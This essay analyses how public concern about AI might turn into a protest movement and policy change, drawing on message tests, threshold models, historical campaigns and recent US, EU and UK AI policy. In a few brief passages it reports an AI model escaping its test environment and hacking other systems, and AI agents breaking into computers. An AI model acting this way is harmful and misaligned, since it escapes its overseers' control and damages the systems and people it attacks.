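ControlAI is now trying to reach the public as well. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the group was working with YouTube creators on videos with titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". That title pairs an extreme threat with an easy action, which fits research on fear appeals. All the videos on ControlAI's own channel had received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration received 1.6 million.

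Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, told the newspaper that the public has a "massive awareness gap". But most American voters already think AI could get out of control, so a lack of awareness is probably not the main obstacle. View counts also don't measure how many people acted. If all 1.6 million views came from different people in Britain, and one in a thousand wrote to their MP, each of the 650 MPs would receive two or three letters on average.

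Starting with extinction may also strongly move a small minority, which the rankings could hide. If 3% of people found a message about extinction extremely compelling and the other 97% disliked it, the message would come last in a best-worst test. But 3% of British adults is more than 1.5 million people, and a movement needs only a small part of them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* acknowledges that early warnings of mortal danger moved many people in the AI safety community to act. It describes these people as unusual, which is probably right, but most activists are unusual.

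A message about extinction can also drive away allies. One reader, commenting on a copy of the LessWrong post on another forum, considered extinction risk massively overblown and refused to join a movement that was only about it, partly because they thought such a movement would help AI companies promote their products. The same reader would join a movement about harms that are already visible. This is only one person, and since extinction risk is a common topic on that forum, they had probably heard the case in more detail than most voters will.

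Some campaigns raise more than one issue. A petition on the UK Parliament website, *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, mentioned both the loss of millions of jobs and a scientist's estimate that AI has a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within 30 years.

The order in which people hear about the harms may matter too. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), one of the few tests since the July attack on Hugging Face, recommends a four-part story. The story starts with current problems such as jobs, children and data centres, then turns to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others. Catastrophic harm comes third, followed by specific remedies such as government testing and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. Engagious reports that this story works with men and women on both the left and the right.

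The recent incidents therefore link the two camps, because they are real and connected to loss of control. Campaigners had no comparable event to point to when the British and American trials took place. But Engagious tested how people reacted to messages, not whether they acted.

The evidence favours starting with nearby harms if the aim is to get signatures from the general public. But the strategy depends on those who sign later caring about catastrophe, which the evidence does not show. Researchers could test this by asking people who had signed a petition about jobs or children to sign one about dangerous AI systems a few months later, and comparing their response with that of similar people who had never been asked to sign the first.

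### Demands that miss the danger

A movement that recruits people over one harm may end up making demands that do nothing about another. Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that worries about loss of control and misuse are not the main reason most people support regulating AI. A movement big enough to matter would therefore have to draw on other motives, such as fear for jobs, environmental concern, dislike of technology companies and anger about inequality, and it would have to ask for what those supporters want in order to keep them.

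Blocking a data centre protects the neighbours' water supply, but the company can build somewhere else, and the AI systems it runs there will be just as dangerous. A national moratorium on data centres could slow AI development, but it would not require anyone to test a system before releasing it. An age limit for chatbots might protect children while doing nothing about AI agents that break into computers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* accepts that legislators could satisfy the public with a small measure of this kind, and that AI companies could portray a campaign as a moral panic.

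The LessWrong post suggests that the public should make AI impossible for politicians to ignore while experts draft the rules. That would help only if the public adopted the experts' demands. People who joined to stop a data centre may feel cheated if campaigners use their support for something else. Leicht's objection is weaker when the public and the experts want the same thing. Compulsory testing before release is a good candidate, since 71% of likely voters supported it in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey even after reading an argument against it.

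### Party politics and violence

A movement could also lose half its potential supporters if AI became a partisan issue. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and recorded whether they signed online petitions. Respondents knew little about AI, and pessimism about its economic effects was widespread. The paper's main conclusion is that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. At the time of the survey, parties in Europe and the United States had said little about AI in their programmes or on social media. Now that American Democrats and Republicans have started to diverge on AI, politicising it could have a different effect and might mobilise people who are loyal to one party.

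The harm a campaign focuses on probably affects which party's voters join. The environment came first in Britain, but in the United States it is already strongly partisan, so a campaign about AI's carbon emissions might attract mostly Democrats. Electricity bills and noise are easier for both parties to oppose, and the campaigns against data centres have supporters in both. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* also describes children's safety as a concern shared by both parties.

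Appeals to resentment of technology companies could also work across party lines. In *UK Compass*, a 2026 study based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, a former teacher in Lancashire says of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." The study says views on AI are fairly consistent across the population and increasingly shape how people vote. The claim about voting is doubtful because AI ranks low among voters' priorities elsewhere, and people often overestimate in surveys how much an issue will affect their vote.

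Both strategies risk violence. The British trial found that anger predicts action, and anger at a company or a local project can turn violent. Warnings of extinction can also lead to violence, because somebody who believes that a company is about to kill everyone may think that attacking it is justified. Even if almost all of the many thousands of people who hear the message stay peaceful, a single person could carry out an attack.

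In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after an alleged threat from a man who had been involved with the protest group Stop AI. The group said he was no longer a member and that it was committed to non-violence. Transformer has also reported that an incident raised doubts about building an activist movement around AI safety, a field whose members had mostly worked behind the scenes in companies, governments and think tanks.

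Extreme tactics can reduce support for a movement even when nobody gets hurt. In experiments published in 2020, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people who read about protesters blocking roads or damaging property identified less with the protesters and supported their cause less. The movement against advanced AI is still small, so many people may first hear of it through its most extreme member.

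## How quiet publics have mobilised before

In December 1979, a speaker proposed a freeze on nuclear weapons to American peace groups, and by June 1982 the idea had enough support to bring up to a million people to a march in New York. The movement against advanced AI is small, as the freeze movement was at first, and anyone who believes a quiet majority would join it must expect similar growth. Social scientists have several explanations for how a public can become active so quickly, sometimes without a change in people's opinions.

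### Why one person can decide what a crowd does

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), Granovetter assumed that each person joins a protest or riot once a certain number of others have joined. He called that number the person's threshold.

Imagine 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. Now suppose the person with threshold 1 needs two others instead. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins, even though the average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51.

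If a share *r* of people are already acting, the share acting in the next round will be *F*(*r*), the share whose threshold is *r* or lower. Growth stops when *F*(*r*) equals *r*. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve around an average of 25. About six people joined when the standard deviation of the thresholds, a measure of their spread, was just under 12.2, but almost everyone did when it was just over 12.2.

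Two publics with almost the same opinions can therefore behave in opposite ways, so polls alone cannot predict mobilisation. The 66% of Americans who want more AI regulation might include many people who would march if a thousand others did, but hardly anyone who would be among the first thousand. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) give an extreme example in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. If everyone in a group has a threshold of 1, each person would join as soon as one other did, but nobody will go first.

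Granovetter also imagined crowds of 100 drawn at random from a large city with the same even spread of thresholds. In 37% of the crowds nobody has a threshold of 0, so nothing happens. In another 14%, one person starts and nobody follows. One small march is therefore weak evidence that the next will be small. If each occasion had an independent one in ten chance of setting off a large protest, ten occasions would give a 65% chance of at least one. But if marches against AI keep drawing on the same few networks, they aren't independent, and several small ones in a row are stronger evidence that the next will be small.

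The example of 100 people probably exaggerates how unpredictable a whole country is. In Macy and Evtushenko's computer simulations, people close to their threshold sometimes acted early or held back. This slight randomness made the outcome more predictable, especially in large groups, because one missing person no longer stopped others from joining. Macy and Evtushenko also note that Granovetter's article included no empirical test. His assumption that people become more willing to join as the crowd grows fails for at least some protesters, such as the Hong Kong students who became less likely to march when they heard of a bigger crowd.

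### Opinions that people hide

Granovetter took people's preferences as given, but people may also conceal them. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argued that people who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. They weigh the rewards and punishments for taking a side in public against the discomfort of hiding their views. Each person who speaks out makes it a little safer for the next, so a government that looks secure can lose most of its support after a minor event.

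Iran is Kuran's main example. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive. In 1991 Kuran used the same theory to explain why the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised almost everyone.

The theory fits AI less well, because Americans risk nothing by telling a pollster they want regulation, and most do say so. Fear of extinction may be better hidden, if Elsey and Moss are right that some people keep quiet about it to avoid looking silly. AI company employees may also have professional reasons to hide their doubts.

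Kuran has extended his idea to democracies, and in the magazine Persuasion he says it explains surprises such as Donald Trump's 2016 victory and Brexit. But polling experts who reviewed the 2016 US polls found little sign that Trump's supporters had hidden their views. More of the error came from voters who decided late and samples that included too many graduates.

Kuran also explains why revolutions look inevitable afterwards. Once people speak freely, historians find plenty of grievances that seem to have made the outcome certain. In hindsight, the polls of 2026 will look like an obvious warning if a mass movement against AI appears in 2027, and like idle talk if none does.

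### Events that focus attention

Something has to make the first people act. In political science, a focusing event is a sudden event that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland's definition adds that the event is fairly rare, does harm or reveals a possible harm, and affects a particular place or group, and that the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time.

*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examines natural disasters and industrial accidents. Most changed which issues dominated debate in their field, and they could lead interest groups to mobilise. Some groups then tried to broaden the issue and others to contain it. After an oil spill, for example, an oil company would rather discuss one captain's mistake than the rules for all tankers. The *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution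 Act of 1990.

Many disasters lead to very little. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, reviewed the research and reported several reasons:

- A single event seldom creates an opportunity for new policy, which usually comes from accumulated experience of a problem.
- The opportunity lasts only while the public and the media are paying attention.
- On bitterly disputed issues, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. School shootings therefore get a great deal of attention but rarely change policy.
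- Governments sometimes respond by giving existing programmes more money without asking whether they work.

Organisation matters too. Birkland found that earthquakes led to more sustained pressure for new policy than hurricanes did, because scientists and engineers had organised to campaign about earthquakes and no similar group existed for hurricanes.

The AI incidents of July to September 2026 meet only part of Birkland's definition. They were sudden, and there were several. But the companies could decide when to disclose what their agents had done. The attacks were also on computer systems, so they left no group of injured people or damaged town to campaign for new rules.

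### The campaign against nuclear tests

Nuclear tests in the atmosphere did harm people. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered radioactive ash on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died that September. By 1955, more than 30 million people in Japan had signed petitions against nuclear weapons. A 1957 Gallup poll found that 63% of Americans supported stopping hydrogen bomb tests if all other countries did the same.

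Most of the American organisations formed after this majority did. Campaigners founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in 1957, and it had about 25,000 members a year later. The chemist Linus Pauling collected more than 9,000 scientists' signatures against testing. Researchers in St Louis asked families for baby teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive substance that reached children through milk. They eventually received about 300,000 teeth. In November 1961, women in about 60 cities stopped work or housework for a day to protest. Organisers claimed that 50,000 took part.

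The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused nuclear testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States soon followed. In August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had given both leaders reasons to reduce tension, so the campaign alone does not explain the treaty. A ban on atmospheric tests was also easy to agree on because other countries could detect violations from a distance. Public pressure may better explain why governments first banned the tests that put fallout in milk. They went on testing underground, and the United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. The movement shrank once most of the visible harm was gone, although the arms race continued.

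### The nuclear freeze

The next large American movement against nuclear weapons began with a new demand. Peace groups had been asking the United States to stop building nuclear weapons unilaterally. In a December 1979 speech, Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, told them that most Americans would agree with them if the Soviet Union had to stop too. Wittner describes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* how her proposal for both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons then spread through local votes. In November 1980, 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts supported it. The campaign put its headquarters in St Louis to appeal to middle America, and won the support of most large churches and 25 national trade unions.

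The nuclear freeze movement began without a disaster. The most likely trigger was the Reagan administration, which was building more nuclear weapons while some of its officials talked about winning a nuclear war. The International Disarmament Institute estimates that 750,000 to a million people marched in New York on 12 June 1982. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in nine. The campaign group Nukewatch counts 18 million votes across the country, 60% in favour.

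Support in polls barely changed over this period. Wittner reports that five polls in 1983 found an average of 72% in favour and 20% against, almost the same as six polls in 1982. Yet protest peaked in June 1982 and then steadily receded, according to The Nation's *Remembering June 12*. Granovetter's model would predict this kind of large change in participation with little change in opinion.

Support in the referendums, at 60%, was also 12 points lower than in the polls. The comparison is rough because the voters were not a cross-section of the country. Still, the White House had campaigned hard against the freeze, and some supporters may have changed their minds or stayed at home. Voting yes was easy, too, since the referendums were not binding.

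The television film *The Day After* was broadcast on 20 November 1983, 17 months after the march, so it cannot have mobilised these people, despite the claim in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. About 100 million Americans watched it, and surveys before and after found little change in opinions on arms policy. Reagan had seen it in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". The film may have had more influence through Reagan than through the rest of its audience.

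The campaign did not win a nuclear freeze. The House of Representatives rejected one freeze resolution by two votes, according to the textbook publisher Macmillan, and passed another in spring 1983. The Senate voted that one down, and Reagan won re-election in 1984 without negotiating a freeze.

Historians disagree about how much the movement influenced Reagan's later arms agreements. Wittner, who sympathises with it, thinks it had a large effect. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that the White House considered the freeze a threat to its weapons programme and possibly to Reagan's re-election in 1984, and made "a huge effort" to counter it. In April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying publicly that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought.

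This is strong evidence that the movement worried the White House and weaker evidence that it changed policy. Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* notes that Reagan credited protests in Europe, which put pressure on allied leaders, but claimed to ignore those at home. He had an obvious motive to deny giving in to domestic opponents, but he had also disliked nuclear weapons for years. The main agreements came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, when the American movement was already declining. Gorbachev did meet Western campaigners and said he had drawn on their ideas. The freeze movement probably changed what Reagan said and made it easier for him to negotiate, but without Gorbachev it would probably have achieved little more.

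### Genetically modified crops in Europe and the United States

Europeans did not reject genetically modified (GM) food from the start. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes, and it sold well.

Two other events that year made people more suspicious. In March, after years of telling people that beef was safe, the British government announced a probable link between "mad cow disease" and a fatal brain disease in humans. In the autumn, the first American GM soya arrived in Europe mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained it. In 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai claimed on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats. Other scientists criticised his work, and British newspapers covered the dispute heavily early in 1999. Support for GM food fell in most European Union countries between 1996 and 1999.

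Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, consumer groups and French small farmers led the opposition to GM food in Europe. Shoppers could refuse to buy the food, so the campaign did not need a march on the scale of New York's. The large British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products in quick succession, and in June 1999 five governments said they would block new approvals. The European Union approved no new GM crops from late 1998 to 2004. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules, but European farmers still grow very few GM crops.

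Many Americans had doubts as well. In a 2001 ABC News poll, 93% wanted compulsory labels on GM food, and about half thought it unsafe. But GM varieties already made up more than half of the American soya crop. Americans trusted their food regulators more than Europeans did, and without labels, shoppers could not easily avoid GM food.

In September 2012, a poll in California found 61% in favour of compulsory labels on genetically modified food. The campaign against the proposal, funded mostly by food and seed companies, spent about $46 million, roughly five times as much as supporters, and the proposal lost in November with 48.6% of the vote. Vermont passed its own labelling law in 2014, but two years later Congress pre-empted it with a weaker national rule that lets companies put the information behind a code that shoppers have to scan.

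The success of the European campaign does not show that campaigners' fears about GM foods were correct. Scientific reviews have since found no evidence that approved GM foods are more dangerous to eat than other foods.

### Gun control in the United States

For years, a large majority of Americans supported stricter gun laws but achieved little nationally. About nine in ten have told pollsters they want background checks on all gun buyers. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later, a proposal to extend the checks received 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster.

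Lack of mobilisation is only part of the explanation. After a shooting killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, more than a million people joined marches across the country. Florida's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a gun to 21 within a month, but Congress passed no comparable law. In 2022, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed its first major gun control law in almost 30 years. The law tightened checks on buyers under 21 but did not require checks on all sales. The delay fits DeLeo and colleagues' point that pressure accumulates over several events.

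Opponents of gun control are better organised and more active than polls suggest. In a 2017 Pew survey, 21% of gun owners had contacted an official about gun policy, compared with 12% of non-owners. Support for background checks also shrinks when people vote on an actual law. In 2016 a proposal to extend them lost in Maine with 48% of the vote, and another barely passed in Nevada. Together with the votes on the freeze and on food labels in California, these results suggest that a majority of 70% or more in polls on AI could narrow to a close vote once opponents campaign.

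### What the outcomes depended on

The table compares the campaigns on four conditions that might explain their results.

| Campaign | Visible harm | Organisations | Main demand | Where citizens could say no | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric tests | Sick fishermen, fallout in milk | New peace groups, scientists | Stop the tests | No direct way | Partial ban after nine years |
| Nuclear freeze | None yet | Peace groups, churches, unions | Both sides stop building weapons | Non-binding referendums | No freeze, disputed influence |
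| GM food in Europe | None proven | Environmental, consumer and farm groups | Keep it out of food | Shops, national governments | No new approvals for over five years |
| GM food in the US | None proven | Consumer and organic food groups | Label it | A few state referendums | Weak national labelling law |
| US gun control | Repeated mass shootings | Strong groups on both sides | Check all buyers | State referendums, elections | Some state laws, limited national law |

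Visible harm alone does not explain the results, since the gun control campaign had the most and the European campaign against GM food had none that scientists could confirm. Every campaign had a simple demand, so that does not explain them either, although Forsberg's decision to include the Soviet Union in the freeze probably helped win over people who would have rejected disarming alone. The freeze campaign spread quickly through existing organisations such as churches and unions, but organised opponents blocked gun control.

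The clearest difference between these cases is whether citizens could say no in a way that had consequences. European shoppers could leave a product on the shelf without having to persuade a parliament. Each refusal took little effort and counted immediately, because supermarkets were afraid of losing customers to one another. Freeze supporters could say no only in votes that the president was free to ignore. The test ban is the exception, since its supporters had no such opportunity and had to wait for two leaders who wanted an agreement. Opponents of data centres can say no through local planning decisions, but a laboratory can develop an advanced AI system without the consent of its customers or neighbours.

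These cases may mislead because people remember them for being large or successful. Movements that grew had a trigger and a demand, but so did many that failed. Including American GM labelling and gun control partly corrects for this. Five cases are still too few to separate the effects of the four conditions from those of other differences, such as the Cold War or the rules of the US Senate. It is also easy to pick out a decisive condition in hindsight, as Kuran warned about revolutions.

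A fairer test would list every technology that worried a majority in a given year, regardless of what happened next, and count how many led to mass action within a decade. The share would probably be low. In a 2019 Pew survey, for example, 79% of Americans said they were concerned about how companies used their personal data. Five years later, there had been no mass protests about it, and the country still had no general national privacy law.

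## When public opinion changes policy

Most policy changes happen without a mass movement, and political scientists disagree about how far these changes depend on what ordinary people want. If ordinary people have some influence without mobilising, politicians may already be responding to the majority who want AI regulated. Otherwise, that majority will make no difference until it mobilises.

### Whether average citizens have any influence

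The best-known evidence that average citizens have almost no influence comes from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed US policy change. For each proposal, they estimated support among middle-income people and affluent people (those at the 90th income percentile). They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and checked whether the government adopted the proposal within four years.

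When Gilens and Page considered middle-income support alone, moving it from its lowest level to its highest raised the estimated chance that a policy was adopted by 64 percentage points. In a regression that held the positions of affluent people and interest groups constant, the increase fell to 3 points. In the same regression, the increase was 76 points for affluent support and 56 for interest-group support.

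This calculation is difficult because the groups usually want the same things, and only their disagreements can show which group has more influence. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien counted those disagreements in the same data in *When do the Rich Win?* Majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on 89.6% of the proposals. They disagreed on 185, of which the affluent got their way on 98 and the middle-income group on 87, a difference that chance could easily produce.

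When only the affluent favoured a proposal, it passed 37% of the time, compared with 26% when only the middle did. The middle got its way in 87 disagreements with the affluent, but in 67 of them this was because a proposal it opposed failed, as most proposals do. People who want new AI rules have the harder task of getting a proposal passed.

Peter Enns uses the term "coincidental representation" for cases where people get what they want because somebody more influential wants it too. In a hypothetical example from his *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), 72% of middle-income people want more school funding and 52% want a higher minimum wage, compared with 60% and 40% of affluent people. A government that listened only to the affluent would still put school funding first, as middle-income people would.

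Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that it is not enough for the middle to get what they want only when the affluent agree. He calculated that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle to see policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns (2015) answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this result came from 5.1% of the data, and that treating the two groups equally would have changed only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004. Gilens is right in principle, because the middle have no protection if the two groups' interests diverge, but Enns's count suggests that such divergence was rare in the period they studied.

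*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) makes a more technical objection to Gilens's earlier work. Gilens had looked only at proposals on which two income groups differed by more than ten points. Selecting proposals this way can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. The invented figures below show how many proposals a government adopts at two levels of support among poorer people.

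| Proposals | 40% of poorer people in favour | 60% of poorer people in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent people are keener | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Poorer people are keener | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All | 36 of 100 (36%) | 34 of 100 (34%) |

In each of the first two rows, more support among poorer people raises a proposal's chance of adoption by ten points. In the bottom row, more support seems to lower that chance slightly, because the proposals poorer people like best are mostly of a kind that rarely passes.

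Gilens and Page's 2014 regression used all the proposals, so this paradox does not explain their result. But they had to estimate how much of the similarity between income groups' opinions came from survey errors. Enns shows that results of this kind are sensitive to that estimate, which he thinks is too high.

None of this proves that governments listen to poorer or middle-income people. When Enns simulated a government that listened only to the affluent, its decisions also appeared to follow poorer people's wishes, because the groups' opinions are so similar. He concludes that one cannot tell from these data which income group has influence. When he analysed the public as a whole, its support mattered about as much as the position of business groups, and both mattered more than the position of mass-membership groups.

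Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019), in *The Party or the Purse?*, studied 49 US Senate votes from 2001 to 2015 and also concluded that earlier research had overstated the influence of the affluent. They argue that party matters too, because politicians pay special attention to their own party's voters. Majorities of both parties' voters want more AI regulation, so party loyalty alone gives senators little reason to oppose it unless their leader opposes it.

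The claim that average citizens have no influence therefore looks too strong, although nobody has shown that they have much. For AI rules, the dispute over which income groups have influence matters less than the contest between the public and a few companies. Majorities at every income level see a high risk to jobs, and "affluent" in these studies does not mean technology investors. Enns notes that the 90th percentile was a family income of just over $155,000 in 2022, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together.

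### When companies prevail

Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, argues that the result of such contests depends on salience. He studied France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, where few voters followed the rules on corporate takeovers, and found that company managers usually got the rules they wanted. Managers had less control over executive pay, which attracted much more public attention. Culpepper (2012), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, sums up the pattern as "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

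Culpepper argues that managers influence quiet issues more through skilled lobbying and legislators' deference to their expertise than through donations. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, adds that reporters defer to managers too. An introduction to later research, *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, explains that governments need companies' knowledge to understand complicated technical questions. This applies especially well to AI, because the companies that build the most advanced systems know far more about them than any legislator does. If Culpepper is right, that knowledge may help the industry more than its donations to super PACs.

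His theory can become circular if people call an issue noisy only after business has lost, so salience should be judged by other evidence. AI in general is quiet, since few voters name it among their top issues. Some AI issues, such as data centres and children's use of chatbots, are much noisier. The theory predicts that companies will usually get their way on technical rules for advanced systems but will have to give ground on subjects that anger parents and neighbours.

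### Why demand may fall after a law passes

Even a public that gets its way may then lose interest. In 1995 Christopher Wlezien compared public opinion to a thermostat, which turns the heating off once a room is warm enough. In his model

R = P\* − P

where *P\** is the amount of a policy that people want, *P* is the amount they have, and *R* is their demand for more. Surveys usually measure only *R*. When a government acts, *P* rises and demand falls, even if nobody has changed their mind about how much they want.

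Wlezien tested the model on US government spending, and defence is the clearest case. More than half of Americans thought the country spent too little on defence in 1980, but fewer than a fifth thought so by 1984, after President Reagan had sharply increased military spending.

The 66% of Americans who wanted more AI regulation in October 2026 may want very different amounts. Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 100 and current policy is at 10. People who want 20 and people who want 90 would both tell a pollster they want more. If Congress passed a modest law that moved policy to 30, the first group would no longer want more, and support for "more regulation" could drop below half. Campaigners who accept a weak law as a first step may find it harder to win the next one.

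The thermostatic effect depends on people noticing what the government has done. The White House accord of 29 September 2026, in which AI companies promised to police themselves, does not seem to have satisfied many people. In surveys over the following weeks, between 66% and 76% of respondents still wanted more regulation or said the government was doing too little. Some may have considered a voluntary accord inadequate, and others had probably never heard of it.

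### The fight over state laws in the United States

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove that provision. The vote was in line with public opinion, since most Americans want more regulation, but that doesn't show that public opinion caused it.

Senators opposed the ban less strongly than the margin suggests. Two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, had negotiated a five-year version of it, and Blackburn abandoned that version only the day before the vote. Once the ban was certain to fail, even Cruz, its main champion, voted to remove it. Most voters had probably never heard of the ban, since it was one provision in an enormous tax and spending bill.

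State politicians probably did more to defeat the ban than voters. Forty attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors had written to Congress against it. They had their own powers to defend, and many had passed laws to protect children or, in Blackburn's Tennessee, musicians whose voices AI can copy. The technology industry was also divided. Anthropic's chief executive opposed the ban, while several other companies and investors wanted national rules. Public opinion helped by making it safe for senators to side with the states. Opponents also only had to block a proposal, which is easier than passing a law.

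Republican leaders tried to put a similar measure into a defence bill later that year, but dropped the idea in early December. Demand Progress, a campaign group that opposed it, then published a poll of 2,257 likely voters. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports that 61% of Democrats and 68% of independents would be less inclined to back a Democrat in Congress who supported blocking state AI laws, while about 15% of each group would be more inclined to.

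These answers measure dislike of pre-emption better than they predict votes. People can truthfully say that one decision would count against a politician and still vote for that politician for other reasons. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries avoided taking a position that week, which suggests he did not expect voters to punish him for waiting.

On 11 December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one achieved less than the ban would have, but it did not require any member of Congress to vote publicly for something unpopular. Public opinion seems to have done more to defeat the ban in Congress than to stop the president from pursuing the same aim by executive order.

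### State laws that companies accept

In September 2026 California adopted AI laws that both OpenAI and Anthropic had backed. Voters also wanted regulation, so we can't tell from the result alone whether voters or the companies influenced it. This is what Enns calls coincidental representation, with companies in place of affluent voters.

Earlier Californian bills are a better test. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety precautions from developers of the largest models and allowed the state to sue them over serious harm. Polls by its supporters found large majorities in favour, but OpenAI, Meta, Google and many investors opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

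Public opinion probably changed little in that year, so it cannot explain why one bill failed and the other became law. The most obvious difference is that the second bill demanded less and met less resistance from companies. Public concern may have kept the subject on the legislature's agenda while companies limited how strict the law could be. However, Newsom also received expert advice between the two decisions, and some of his objections to the first bill were about its design.

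Illinois has a law on audits of AI companies, and such audits resemble the outside checks that many voters say they want. Compulsory testing was popular in every competitive state and district that the Program for Public Consultation surveyed, so voters' wishes can't explain why Illinois acted and other states did not. Opinion varies much less between states than law does, so the differences in law must come largely from other causes, such as a determined legislator, the party in power or the companies' attitude to a particular bill.

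### The accord, Europe and Britain

The White House accord came soon after the summer's AI incidents, when polls showed that most Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. President Trump, who had called warnings about AI a hoax, would have had less reason to hold an event for the accord if the public had been indifferent. The incidents themselves and the lab heads' own calls for a slower pace could also explain his decision. Public concern may have influenced the decision to act, but companies got the form of action that suited them best.

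The European Union's recent changes to its AI Act fit Culpepper's theory better than any American decision. The Act was due to impose duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Heads of large European companies had publicly asked for a delay, and the technical standards that companies needed were late. There is little sign that voters wanted the delay, and concern about AI had grown over the previous year in several member states.

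The same amending law added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which apply from December 2026. So European governments tightened the rules on a harm that had caused public outrage while allowing more time for duties that few voters could describe. One law is weak evidence for a general theory, though, and the bans were also easier to write and cost most companies very little.

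Britain has followed a similar path. The Labour government came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but by September 2026 it had not introduced a bill. It had, however, extended the Online Safety Act to chatbots after people used Grok to make fake intimate images. Most Britons want an independent regulator with real powers, so a lack of public support does not explain the delay. Ministers want investment from AI companies, and British newspapers reported in 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration. The delay looks like a choice by political leaders at least as much as a result of industry lobbying.

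| Decision | Did the result match majority opinion? | Most likely main influence |
|---|---|---|
| US Senate removes ban on state laws, July 2025 | Yes | State officials, with public support |
| US executive order against state laws, December 2025 | No | President and parts of the industry |
| California's laws, September 2026 | Yes, broadly | Unclear, since the public and two companies agreed |
| Illinois's audit law | Yes, broadly | Unclear, probably state politicians |
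| White House accord, September 2026 | Partly | Incidents and public concern on timing, companies on content |
| EU delay of high-risk duties, July 2026 | Probably not | Companies and officials |
| British bill still missing, September 2026 | No | Ministers |

The last column contains judgements, because outsiders seldom know what a politician was thinking. Two people could reasonably fill in several rows differently.

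### Acting before the public does

Politicians and companies also change course because they expect people to object, which is how V. O. Key's latent opinion can have an effect. In 1995 James Stimson, Michael MacKuen and Robert Erikson compared shifts in the American public's general mood with later changes in national policy. They found that policy followed the mood partly because voters replaced politicians, and partly because sitting politicians changed course first to avoid losing their seats. Their measure covered broad support for more or less government, which voters express at every election, but politicians have much less experience of what voters will do about AI.

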